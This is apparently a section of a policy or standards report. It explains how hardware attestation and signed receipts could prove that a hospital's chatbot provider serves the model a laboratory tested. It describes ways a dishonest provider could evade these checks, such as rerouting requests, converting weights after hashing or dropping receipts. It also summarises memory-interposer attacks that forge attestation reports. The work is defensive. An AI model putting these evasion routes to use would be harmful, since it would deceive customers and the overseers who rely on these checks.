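For those checks, the IETF has a common format for signed statements from devices. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (RFC 9711), by Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, defines a token as a set of claims, which here means individual pieces of information. A simple token might contain a device's serial number, its manufacturer, the name and version of its software, and a nonce. A nonce is an unpredictable number that the verifier sends and the device includes in its signed reply, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as new.

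Two features of the format are particularly useful for AI servers, which contain many devices. First, a GPU with its own key can sign its own token, and the server can nest that token inside its own. If the two were sent separately, an attacker could pair a bad server with a good token from someone else's GPU. Second, the format has four possible results for comparing a measurement with its reference value: success, failure, not run and absent. Many home-made monitoring systems would fail to distinguish the last three or, worse, treat "not run" as "no problem found".

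But the RFC makes no individual claim mandatory, tells receivers to ignore claims they don't understand unless an application requires otherwise, and leaves the verifier's rules to local policy. The "entity" in its name can be a chip, a process or a whole server, but never an organisation, so a token can't by itself express a provider's promise about all its servers. A standard format also doesn't make a value true. The RFC includes a location claim with latitude and longitude, but the owner of a smuggled chip could enter any location if they controlled the software.

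Profiles fill some of these gaps for particular uses. The profile from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, requires a particular signing algorithm. It also states that it does not distinguish between evidence-gathering software that has been attested and software that the verifier trusts without attestation. More specifications should state such limits. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes standard claims for the integrity of a model's parameters and the provenance of its training data, but it is an individual's draft that the IETF has not adopted.

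The hospital doesn't want to interpret dozens of hashes from several chip makers. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, a draft usually shortened to AR4SI, have the verifier translate them into grades. The grades cover up to eight aspects of a machine: its identity, configuration, loaded software, files, hardware, memory isolation, storage encryption and the sources of its data. Each aspect gets a single whole number, which falls into one of four tiers:

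| Tier | Meaning | Standard values | Privately defined values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The verifier draws no conclusion | −1, 0, 1 | – |
| Affirming | The evidence supports trust in this aspect | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | There is a known problem or gap | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
| Contraindicated | The machine is untrustworthy in this respect | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |

If several values apply, the verifier must report one from the worst tier. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines the message that carries the grades to the relying party.

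AR4SI includes only states that could lead a relying party to act differently, and a committee should apply much the same test when choosing claims. It also allows very short policies. For example, the hospital could accept a server only if every aspect it cares about is affirming.

Still, results in the same tier can differ in important ways. For loaded software, a value of 2 means the machine loaded only approved software during and after start-up, while 3 covers only start-up. Both values fall in the affirming tier, even though an AI server may run for weeks without restarting. A verifier also doesn't have to show how it reached a grade, so two verifiers might award the same tier even if one checked much more strictly.

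The bigger gap for AI is that none of the eight aspects covers a model's identity. The "loaded software" aspect also covers other objects in memory, so a verifier could include a weight hash there, but the hospital then couldn't tell an unapproved model from an unapproved driver. The draft allows later documents to add aspects, so a committee should ask for one called something like "model identity", with exact definitions of its values.

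### Rewriting the hospital's claim

The provider's sentence needs several rewrites. A first attempt might be:

> The weights that answer the hospital's requests have the same hash as the weights that the laboratory tested on 3 March 2027.

This claim names a subject and a property, but it also needs to define how the hash is computed. A large model comes in many files, and two people who hash them in different ways will get different results for the same model. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an individual's IETF draft for a signed record of each answer, offers three methods: hash a single weight file, join all the weight files in alphabetical order and hash the result, or hash a manifest that lists the hash of every file. The manifest is the best choice here because it can also cover the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. The same weights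 can behave differently with a different tokenizer.

The claim needs to state numerical precision separately. Tsyrulnikov warns that a model hash identifies the stored files, not the form in which the computer runs them. A provider could load the tested 16-bit files, convert the numbers to 8 bits on the way into the chip and still report a matching hash. The claim can permit several precisions only if the laboratory has tested each one. Common Criteria has the same rule for products with more than one permitted configuration.

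The claim should also cover the system prompt, which can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights. If the prompt includes today's date, its hash changes daily, so the claim can fix the hash of a template and allow only the date to vary. The claim excludes the hospital's own instructions and settings because the hospital controls them.

Filters are harder to cover in a claim because the provider may need to update them within hours when someone discovers a new way to misuse the model. A claim that froze them for three months would be irresponsible. The claim can instead leave out the filter rules and allow a filter only to block an answer, not to rewrite it or pass the request to another model. Anthropic's practice of sending some requests to a weaker model would break this claim unless the claim also named the second model and the laboratory had tested it. The drawback of leaving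 out the rules is that if the provider loosens a filter, the hospital may see harmful answers that the laboratory never saw.

The last item is the update policy. In this version, the provider promises to keep the tested release for three months, and any change to the manifest ends the claim. The sentence now reads:

> From 8 March to 7 June 2027, every answer that the provider returns to the hospital comes from the release that the laboratory tested on 3 March 2027, as listed in manifest 7c1e….

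The rest goes into a structured version, which software can process and a lawyer can still read:

```yaml
claim: served-model-identity
subject: the release in manifest sha256:7c1e…
property: produced every answer returned to the hospital
scope: all requests to the hospital's endpoint, including retries
components:
  weights: fixed by hash in the manifest
  tokenizer: fixed by hash in the manifest
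  precision: 16-bit, with no conversion after loading
  system_prompt: template fixed by hash; only the date may vary
  filters: rules excluded; may block, but not rewrite or reroute
  fallback_models: none
  hospital_prompt_and_settings: excluded
valid:
  from: 2027-03-08
  to: 2027-06-07
  ends_early_if: manifest changes, or laboratory withdraws its report
threat_model:
  covered: provider staff who control all software outside the TEEs
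  not_covered: physical attacks on the chips; a dishonest chip maker
evidence:
  - laboratory's signed report, containing the manifest hash
  - attestation of the processor and every GPU, under 24 hours old
  - signed receipt for each answer, containing the hospital's nonce
  - independent review of the serving software, named by measurement
decision_for_each_answer:
  1_reject: a signature fails, or any fixed component differs
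  2_inconclusive: any evidence is missing, stale or unreadable
  3_accept: everything else
decision_for_each_day:
  reject: any answer rejected, or over 0.1% of answers inconclusive
assumptions:
  - the TEEs isolate software as their makers specify
  - the chip makers' signing keys are secret
  - the laboratory hashed the same files that it tested
not_claimed:
  - that the test was adequate or the answers are medically correct
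  - that the filters are as strict as they were during the test
  - that the provider deletes or cannot read the hospital's data
  - that the same question would get the same answer twice
```

The daily rule limits how many receipts the provider can lose, because a dishonest provider would much prefer an inconclusive result to a rejection. Without the rule, the provider could serve a cheaper model whenever it liked and claim to have lost the receipts. If the hospital receives 10,000 answers a day, the provider can lose ten receipts before the claim fails for that day.

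Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a similar set of verdicts on a software emulation of a security chip. Good, fresh evidence produced the verdict "attested". Changing the measurement that represented the model produced "contested", and replaying old evidence produced "expired". The experiment shows that software can distinguish these outcomes, but it can't show that a real data centre deserves trust, because it used an emulated chip and a stand-in for the model.

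None of the decisions relies on the provider's word alone. Tsyrulnikov classifies every entry in a receipt by what could confirm it. The model's name and version are only assertions, while the hospital can check the hash of an answer by recomputing it from the answer it received. A receipt also records whether the service is running in "production" or "evaluation" mode. Tsyrulnikov forbids verifiers from treating "production" as a good sign, because a dishonest provider would write it anyway. The entry is useful only because verifiers will reject a test system honestly marked "evaluation".

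The evidence list includes a review of the serving software because that software writes the receipts, and a matching answer hash doesn't prove that the model produced the answer. The hardware can show which software is running, but somebody has to read the code to confirm that it sends every request to the right weights and converts nothing. The list names GPUs separately because Tsyrulnikov's receipts cover only the attestation of the main processor.

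### Models that change every week

Some providers will not keep a release unchanged for three months. If a provider releases a new version every seven days and a full laboratory test takes ten days, each report arrives three days after the provider has retired the tested model. The provider could hold back each release until its test is finished, but that would also delay security fixes.

A better approach is to change the subject of the claim from one release to a list:

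> Every answer comes from a release that was on the laboratory's signed list before the provider first served it.

The laboratory adds a manifest hash to the list each week, with the date and the kind of test it ran. The wording of the claim and the verifier's rule stay the same. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires claimants to maintain an assurance case as the system changes, and this arrangement keeps that work manageable because only the part about testing needs new evidence every week.

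The weekly test will usually be the short one. If the laboratory runs the full test once a quarter, 12 of every 13 weekly releases will have had only the short test. The list must show which releases these are, and the hospital should decide in advance how long it will accept short tests alone. Time is only a crude guide to how much the system has changed, because one week's update might fix a typing error in the system prompt and the next might retrain the model.

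The claim needs an expiry date for the model's last full test as well as for the attestation token. Microsoft's *Azure Attestation EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* gives each attestation result an issue time and an expiry time, after which nobody may accept it. That protects the hospital from stale evidence about a machine, but a token issued a minute ago can still correctly describe a model whose last full test was a year ago.

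The frozen release is probably still the better product for a hospital, even at a higher price. The list suits customers who value new features and can tolerate some surprises.

### Claims that something did not happen

The claim "No copy of the weights left the site" has a subject and a property, but no obvious decision rule, because nobody has a list of every way data might have left the site. The hospital can check "every answer" in its own claim because it receives every answer and can notice a missing receipt.

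An empty alarm log is weak evidence, since the alarm may have been off. Receipts don't help either, because Tsyrulnikov states that they can't prove deletion or that the set of receipts is complete. A decision rule for absence must therefore distinguish "the monitor ran and found nothing" from "the monitor didn't run". Existing formats allow this, since a verifier can report "not run" in an EAT, or give an AR4SI grade of 0, which a relying party should treat as if the verifier had made no claim.

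The drafter can then replace the absence with a quantity that somebody measured:

> The network links listed in Annex A have carried a total of no more than 100 gigabytes out of the site since the operator created the weights.

The limit has to be based on the smallest copy worth stealing. A model that takes up a terabyte at 16-bit precision shrinks to about 250 gigabytes at 4 bits, and that copy might still be useful to a thief. The claim counts from the day the weights were created because, under a limit of 100 gigabytes a month, a thief could remove the whole 4-bit copy in three months while the operator passed every monthly check.

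This wording works for a site that only trains or tests models, but not for a busy public service. At four kilobytes each, 25 million ordinary answers would use up the 100 gigabytes, and after that the total couldn't be used to distinguish customer traffic from theft. Such a site would need separate limits for each destination or type of traffic, and evidence that the gateway classifies traffic correctly.

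Even the narrower claim depends on Annex A listing every link. An inspector can compare the annex with the building's cabling, but may miss a mobile phone or a cable installed the next day. The "not claimed" field should list unlisted links, disks carried out by hand, and training another model to imitate this one using its public answers. Many customers will read only the claim's title, so it should be "limit on outbound data" rather than "weights secured", which nobody will have checked.

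## How hardware attestation shows what a machine is running

The hospital's claim requires attestation of the processor and every GPU that serves its chatbot. This evidence comes from a server that the provider owns and could have tampered with. The evidence can still be convincing because the signing key sits inside the chip, where the provider's software can't reach it, and because software can add to the chip's record of what it has loaded but can't erase anything.

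### From power-on to a signed report

When a server powers on, the first instructions come from read-only memory that the manufacturer built into a chip. No earlier code can measure these instructions, so they form part of the root of trust, along with the chip's secret keys. OpenPRoT's *Attestation*, part of the specification for open-source security chip firmware, states that a verifier has to assume that the read-only code has no vulnerabilities, that nobody can extract the secrets in the chip's fuses, and that the random number generator is sound. If any of these assumptions is wrong, every later check can pass on a compromised machine.

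Each stage of start-up then measures the next one before running it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the read-only code hashes the bootloader, and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel. The kernel could then hash an application. A malicious bootloader could report false hashes for everything it loads, but it can't alter its own hash, which the read-only code stored before running it.

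That place is often a register that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend it, using the formula

*new value* = *H*(*old value* ‖ *m*)

where *m* is the hash of the next component, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and *H* is the hash function. If the register starts at zero and the server loads firmware, a bootloader and a kernel with hashes *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, it ends up holding

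*H*(*H*(*H*(0 ‖ *m*₁) ‖ *m*₂) ‖ *m*₃).

An attacker who replaces the bootloader changes the register's value from the second step onwards. To hide this, the attacker would have to find a later measurement that returns the register to the approved value, which a sound hash function makes infeasible. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the final value. Normally only a restart clears the register, and then the read-only code runs first again.

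The register's final value doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection because a verifier can run the logged measurements through the formula, and an edited log won't reproduce the register's value.

The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* lets devices report both a hash of their current firmware and a "journey" digest, a running hash of the firmware loaded since the last reset. If a device ran malicious firmware and then switched to a good version without a reset, the current hash would match the expected value but the journey digest wouldn't.

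The formula protects measurements only after they reach the register. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a Trusted Platform Module, a common security chip with such registers, depends on other code to collect and supply the measurements. If an attacker takes over the kernel and stops it from reporting what it loads, the register still looks normal.

The verifier requests evidence by sending a nonce, which the hardware signs together with the register values. This shows that the signature is new, but the measurements may be much older, because the server may have loaded the software a month ago. A signed timestamp has the same limitation, and many TEEs don't have a trusted clock.

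The verifier must also know that the signing key belongs to a real chip, since anyone can write a program that imitates one. The manufacturer therefore signs a certificate for each chip's public key, and a chain of certificates leads back to a root key that the manufacturer publishes. The system's security therefore also depends on the factory. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the installation of keys can forge evidence. Generating the secret key inside the chip reduces this danger, but the manufacturer must still check that the key it certifies came from the chip and not from an attacker.

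### From evidence to a decision

The IETF's architecture separates several jobs that a single company might otherwise do alone. Besides the attester, the verifier and the relying party, it includes an endorser, usually the manufacturer, who vouches for the hardware. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that the verifier should expect, and the verifier's owner writes the rules for comparing them. These rules can require one exact value, or accept any value from a list or any firmware version above a minimum.

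Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the server gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model suits a chatbot provider with thousands of customers, because one check can serve all of them. It also keeps the server's firmware details from customers, one of whom might use them to plan an attack. However, the provider can keep showing a good result until it expires, even if the server has since changed.

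A verifier can follow the certificates itself, or it can accept a token from a checking service run by the chip maker or the cloud company. If the cloud company is also the provider making the claim, its service gives the hospital no independent check. Spina and colleagues wrote a framework for continuous attestation for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They want operators to disclose which services a relying party has to trust besides the chip maker's keys.

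### Why an AI server needs a composite proof

A report from the main processor doesn't cover the GPUs, which do nearly all of a model's computation. Each GPU has its own firmware and its own signing key. A provider could run approved software in the processor's TEE and connect the processor to a GPU that lets the operator read all the data on it.

Birkholz and colleagues call a machine of this sort a composite device. Their example is a large network router in which each slot produces its own evidence, and a "lead attester" collects it and adds a description of how the parts fit together. In an AI server, the processor's TEE can be the lead attester. The description matters because a server with eight GPUs should fail if it sends only seven good reports. Spina and colleagues require a report from every GPU and reject the whole machine if one fails, but they label their GPU guidance "informative",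 meaning optional, because the technology is changing and varies by vendor.

They also want each GPU's nonce to be computable from the same inputs as the processor's nonce, such as the verifier's challenge and the server's public key. That stops the provider from combining fresh evidence about the processor with an old GPU report. It wouldn't by itself stop a provider that owns thousands of GPUs from passing the nonce to a healthy one in another building. To rule that out, the processor's TEE has to send its data through an encrypted session that only the GPU that signed the report can open.

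Current hardware can protect these links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server that combined Nvidia's confidential mode with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE. That system encrypts data and commands travelling between the processor and the GPUs, and traffic between GPUs. It also protects the model and the customer's data while they are in GPU memory.

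Network cards remain outside the protected area. On an ordinary AI server, a card can read directly from a GPU's memory, which is the fastest way to move data between servers. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass through the CPU, where software can encrypt it before it reaches the card. Asad and Grunseid expect a newer protocol, TDISP, to bring suitable cards inside the protected area and restore the direct route. The cards will then handle unprotected data, so a verifier will need evidence about them too.

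OpenPRoT's firmware can request evidence from network cards, storage controllers and accelerators over SPDM, the device-identity protocol that GPUs also use, and check it without an outside connection. The Open Compute Project's profile gives such devices a common format for this evidence, with four required items: the nonce, an identifier for the profile, the measurements, and whether debugging is on. Debugging matters because it can let an operator read or change a device's memory while the firmware hash still matches.

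A composite proof currently covers only one server. Spina and colleagues leave training runs that span many servers to future work, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to standardise claims about how a developer trained a frontier model.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid used a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs to run the same jobs with protection on and off. Their main tests of inference (running a finished model) used long answers of 2,048 tokens and short ones of 256. A token is a piece of text, typically a word or part of one.

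| Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Typically about 1% of throughput, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | Each step takes about 10–13% longer |
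| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | Each step takes about 24% longer |

The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which tested Nvidia's newer B300, found that matrix multiplication stayed within about 0.2% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds for every command that the processor sends to a GPU. A popular serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, adding more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Software can remove most of this delay by bundling the commands, or by no longer making the GPU wait while each token travels back to the processor.

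Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it reduces their bandwidth by about 10–18%. This slows training more than inference because GPUs constantly exchange results during training. An inference operator can reduce the slowdown by splitting the model across fewer GPUs. In one test, four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight.

The 10–13% figure comes from researchers at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor with an obvious interest in low numbers, though they also published unflattering results. They tested one server and didn't measure attestation itself or traffic between servers, so their results don't show how much a training run on thousands of GPUs would slow down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput on the H100, an older chip. It also found that a larger model could reach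 its capacity with fewer simultaneous requests, so providers should test with their own traffic.

For the hospital's service, a 3% loss would mean running about 31 servers instead of 30, which is a weak argument against requiring attestation for medical uses. Providers that haven't adapted their software have a better argument, but it supports a transition period rather than a permanent exemption.

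### Releasing the key only after the check

Attestation on its own only produces a report, and somebody has to act on it. In NIST's draft report IR 8320E, from May 2026, Bartock and colleagues describe a way to make the consequence automatic. The model stays encrypted, and a server receives the decryption key only after it passes attestation. They set this up in four stages, numbered from 0:

- Stage 0: configure a virtual machine that runs in a TEE.
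- Stage 1: set up a remote attestation service to check it.
- Stage 2: set up the relying party, which decides what the machine may receive.
- Stage 3: run the procedure that releases the key.

In their example, a program inside a TDX virtual machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. It obtains a signed hardware report that includes the public key and sends it to Intel's attestation service, which returns a signed token. The program sends the token to a "key broker", which checks it against a policy. If the token passes, the broker fetches the key that decrypts the model from a key management system, which has its own policy. The broker then encrypts that key so that only the program's private key can recover it. Someone who intercepts the message can't recover the model's key, and a machine that fails the check can't decrypt the model.

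The example runs a small model that predicts diabetes risk on Microsoft's cloud, without a GPU. A committee can borrow the sequence, but it shouldn't copy the sample policy. Bartock and colleagues write that the policy requires both TDX and up-to-date firmware, but the printed version sets the option that enforces the firmware requirement to "false". It also contains no hash of the program or the model, so it apparently allows the broker to give the key to any genuine TDX machine, whatever software it runs. This is probably a simplification for the demonstration, since the draft's general discussion mentions policies that require a specific approved model, but people tend to copy sample code.

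Key release also protects the model's owner better than it protects the hospital. It can stop a cloud company from copying a developer's weights, but a provider that controls the key broker can write a policy that approves any machine it chooses. The hospital therefore needs to see the attestation results itself and can't rely on the provider's server having received a key.

### Checking a machine that stays on

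The procedure in IR 8320E checks a machine before it receives the key. An AI server may then run for weeks. Spina and colleagues point out that a machine can pass its check at start-up and later load unauthorised code, fall victim to malware that hides in the kernel, or begin sending data to an attacker. None of that changes the start-up measurements. Their Continuous Remote Attestation Framework, a public review draft dated May 2026, therefore adds repeated checks and sorts evidence into three layers:

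| Layer | What the checks cover | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Genuine hardware, firmware versions, debugging switched off | Pass or fail |
| Image | The kernel, programs, model files, system prompts and filter rules that the machine loaded | Pass or fail |
| Runtime | Changes to the kernel, newly started programs, outgoing network connections | Pass, alert or fail |

The runtime checks run every 60 seconds by default. An "alert" records unusual behaviour without shutting down the service, so operators can use it while they learn what is normal. If a machine stops reporting, the framework treats it as failed after two intervals, the recommended limit, which is two minutes at the default setting. Otherwise an attacker could hide a failure by blocking the report. After a restart, the machine must be verified again from the beginning.

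If the hospital receives 10,000 answers a day, about seven arrive each minute. A change that a runtime check detects within a minute therefore affects about seven answers, but the same change could affect nearly all 10,000 if the hospital relied on day-old evidence. The 24-hour limit in the hospital's claim is reasonable for start-up measurements, but a claim that covers runtime behaviour should set a much shorter one.

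Sending all raw evidence to an outside verifier every minute would be impractical, because a thorough check of the kernel can involve gigabytes of memory. Spina and colleagues propose a "split verifier", in which one component gathers the measurements and another appraises them. Both run inside the TEE or right next to it, and only signed verdicts leave the machine. This also keeps details of the customer's work private and makes it harder for an outsider to tamper with the appraisal.

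It does mean that the provider's machine appraises itself. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a badly configured appraiser could sign "pass" for software that should fail, and they recommend including a hash of the appraiser's rules in the evidence. They also stop tenants from overriding the platform vendor's reference values, so that a tenant's dishonest employee can't approve a modified kernel. That doesn't help the hospital if the provider is also the platform vendor. Somebody independent would have to approve the appraiser's rules and check their hash from outside.

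Spina and colleagues acknowledge that runtime checks miss some attacks. The basic kernel checks don't detect some techniques for redirecting kernel functions, and an attacker who behaves like the normal workload won't trigger an alarm. Changing a value in memory, such as a setting that marks a user as an administrator, may also go undetected. Physical attacks are outside the framework's scope. GPUs are especially hard to monitor because vendors have no standard way to report how software behaves on them, and Nvidia's confidential mode turns off detailed profiling to avoid leaking data. An attacker could probably alter the weights in a GPU's memory after loading without being detected.

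The framework's treatment of weights doesn't fit the hospital's claim either. Spina and colleagues avoid the delay of hashing files that can exceed 100 gigabytes by relying on authenticated encryption, which makes decryption fail if someone without the key has altered the file. They consider this equivalent to hashing, which may be true when the attacker is an outsider, but a provider that holds the key can use it to encrypt a cheaper model. The hospital needs the server to hash the decrypted files and compare the hashes with the laboratory's manifest. Hashing a terabyte at, for example, two gigabytes per second would take a little over eight minutes, which seems tolerable for a server that then runs for weeks.

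### The hospital's claim, step by step

The hospital's claim is that every answer comes from the release the laboratory tested, which is listed in manifest 7c1e…. The passport model fits this claim well. An independent verifier checks the server at least once a day, and the hospital puts its own nonce in each question. If the developer encrypts the stored weights, the server first obtains the key as NIST's draft describes. The serving software then hashes the decrypted files and extends a register with the manifest's hash before it answers any questions.

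| Step | Who sends what | What the recipient checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The laboratory sends the verifier the signed manifest of the release it tested | The laboratory's signature |
| 2 | An independent reviewer sends the verifier the measurement of the serving software it examined | The reviewer's signature and the software version |
| 3 | The chip makers send the verifier their root certificates and lists of acceptable firmware | That these really come from the chip makers |
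| 4 | The verifier sends the server a nonce | Nothing; the server includes it in its evidence |
| 5 | The server sends the verifier reports from the processor and all eight GPUs, the measurement log, and two public keys that the processor's report covers: one for connections and one for receipts | Certificates, nonces, GPU count, the log against the registers, and every measurement against its reference value |
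| 6 | The verifier sends the server a signed result containing the manifest's hash, both public keys and an expiry time | Nothing; the server stores it and shows it to customers |
| 7 | The server sends the hospital the result when the hospital connects | The verifier's signature, the expiry time, and whether the connection uses the key in the result |
| 8 | The hospital sends a question and a nonce | Nothing; the server includes the nonce in its receipt |
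| 9 | The server sends the hospital an answer and a signed receipt | The receipt's signature and nonce, the hash of the answer, and the manifest's hash |

If the provider modifies the serving software to send some questions to a cheaper model, the software's measurement changes and the verifier rejects the server at step 5. If the provider keeps the approved software but loads a different release, the manifest's hash is wrong. If it reuses reports from when it ran the approved software and release, the nonces don't match.

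A dishonest provider could try to run the promised software on one server, show everyone that server's attestation, and handle the hospital's questions on another machine. Checking the connection key at step 7 prevents this, because only the attested server holds the matching private key. Spina and colleagues call this property transport binding.

However, many large services decrypt incoming traffic at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers. The hospital then sees the load balancer's key instead of the attested server's. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments. The simplest remedy is a load balancer that forwards encrypted connections without decrypting them. Alternatively, the hospital's software can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first that only the attested server can decrypt. Working versions of this exist, but nobody has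 standardised them.

Someone could still cheat and pass every check in the table by getting approval for serving software that converts the weights to 8 bits after hashing the files. Only the reviewer in step 2 can catch this conversion.

### Reference values nobody has examined

A measurement identifies software precisely but doesn't show whether the software can be trusted. Birkholz and colleagues concede that attestation shows a system is in a good state only "for some value of 'good'". If the provider supplies both the serving software and its reference value, a match means that the provider is running what it intended to run. That is useful against a hacker who has broken into the server, but it gives no protection against a dishonest provider, which the hospital's threat model includes.

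Existing specifications focus much more on matching measurements than on examining the measured components. The Open Compute Project's profile requires measurements, but pointers to their reference values and to outside endorsements, such as those from the project's own security review programme, are optional. Spina and colleagues require the verifier to confirm that a machine runs exactly the components on its signed list. Checking those components for known vulnerabilities is optional, so a machine can pass with a publicly documented flaw.

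A common format for reference values would help verifiers collect them from many suppliers. The IETF has proposed one, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* listed as a draft in early 2026. OpenPRoT already uses this format and requires a trusted authority to sign the values. A signature shows who issued a value but doesn't show that the signer has read the code.

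Examining the code is laborious, and frequent updates add to the work. Suppose a provider uses three approved firmware versions, four GPU drivers and five releases of its serving software. A verifier that compares only the register's final value needs 60 reference values, one for each combination. If it reads the log and checks each component separately, it needs only 12. Somebody still has to examine those 12 pieces of software, and the provider may not have the source code for the firmware or the drivers.

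Reviewers read source code, but the server measures the compiled program. A reviewer therefore has to compile the source independently and get a file identical to the one measured, or trust whoever compiled it. Publishing each release in a public log would let other people repeat the check. Providers can make checking easier by putting the functions most important to the claim (loading the weights, choosing which model answers and writing receipts) into a small program that rarely changes.

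Urgent security fixes need a separate rule, because a hospital shouldn't have to choose between software with a known vulnerability and software that nobody has reviewed. The verifier could give a newly patched server a "warning" grade for a fixed number of days, and the hospital could decide in advance which uses to allow during that time. Each reference value should come with a short record of who examined the software, which version of the source they read, whether they reproduced the compiled file and what they looked for. The record should include what they looked for because a reviewer who searched only for memory errors might well have missed the line that converts the weights to 8 bits.

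## How attestation fails and how strong a claim it can carry

The hospital's claim depends on TEEs isolating software as their makers specify and on the signing keys being secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke that isolation on current Intel and AMD servers and extracted keys that let them sign false reports, which passed verification. A relying party therefore can't count on the evidence to reveal an attack, and a standard has to state which failures can occur with each claim still expected to hold.

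| Failure | Claims that fall | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen attestation key | Every claim that relies on reports signed with it | Not in the reports; perhaps one chip identity appears in two places |
| Side channel, a leak through timing, power use or memory traffic | Secrecy of data and weights | Usually only when researchers publish it |
| Physical access to memory | Secrecy, and often model identity | A broken seal, or a device that an inspector finds |
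| Flawed firmware | Either or both, until the operator installs a fix | A vendor's bulletin, compared with the version in the report |
| Dishonest or compromised supplier | Potentially all | Possibly never |
| Diverted connection | That the attested server gave this answer | Analysis of the protocol, ideally before anyone uses it |
| Harmful software with a correct proof | Claims about behaviour; the identity claim stands | Someone reads the code or tests the model |

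### Attacks through the memory

TEEs encrypt the data that a processor keeps in separate memory modules. An attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and the processor to observe or interfere with the traffic. Researchers have published at least four interposer attacks on server TEEs since October 2025.

| Attack | Products | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
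|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Ability to read and change SGX-protected memory; SEV-SNP protection also broken |
| WireTap (October 2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |
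| DDRop (September 2026) | The same three technologies with DDR5 memory | $159 in parts | On TDX, private memory and a false launch measurement |

SGX is Intel's older technology for isolating single programs, and SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX. DDR5 is the newer type of memory.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster* (2026), a summary of TEE.fail, that defenders used to take comfort from the price of such equipment, which earlier work had put at about $170,000. The team built its own from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. SecurityWeek also describes second-hand electronics in *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and puts the Battering RAM device at $50. The cost given in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) excludes labour and development, but the plans are public, so an imitator wouldn't have to repeat the development.

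TEE.fail is the most damaging of the four for the hospital's claim. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with the status "UpToDate", which is supposed to mean the machine is fully patched and trustworthy. They could then sign reports for software running outside any TEE. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and a language-model application passed the check with no TEE protection. A provider that did this could answer the hospital's questions with any model, and every check in the earlier nine-step exchange could still succeed.

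DDRop works without a stolen key. A processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that the contents are current, so the interposer can make it accept old data as new. De Meulemeester and colleagues gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and Intel's trusted firmware returned a valid report containing the false value. Revoking keys is a poor remedy because the key is genuine and still inside the chip.

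Neither chip maker treats these attacks as defects. Intel (2025) declined to assign a vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM because it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the later attack doesn't change that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same of the class of attacks that includes Battering RAM.

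The companies are at least consistent, but many buyers understand confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider itself, which has physical access to the servers. Intel advises relying parties in a bulletin to find out how well a platform is physically protected. Few hospitals are likely to read that bulletin, so a standard should require the provider to disclose how well the platform is protected.

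Better settings and firmware checks give only partial protection. Intel recommends an optional mode that checks memory integrity cryptographically, which gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. On TDX, that mode would also stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's firmware now checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and records the check in the attestation report. Battering RAM evades this check because it begins tampering after start-up.

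A lasting fix for the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks requires new processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to encryption that always produces the same output for the same data at the same address, and says that only a change to the processor's encryption engine can correct this. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't make that change on existing processors with an update.

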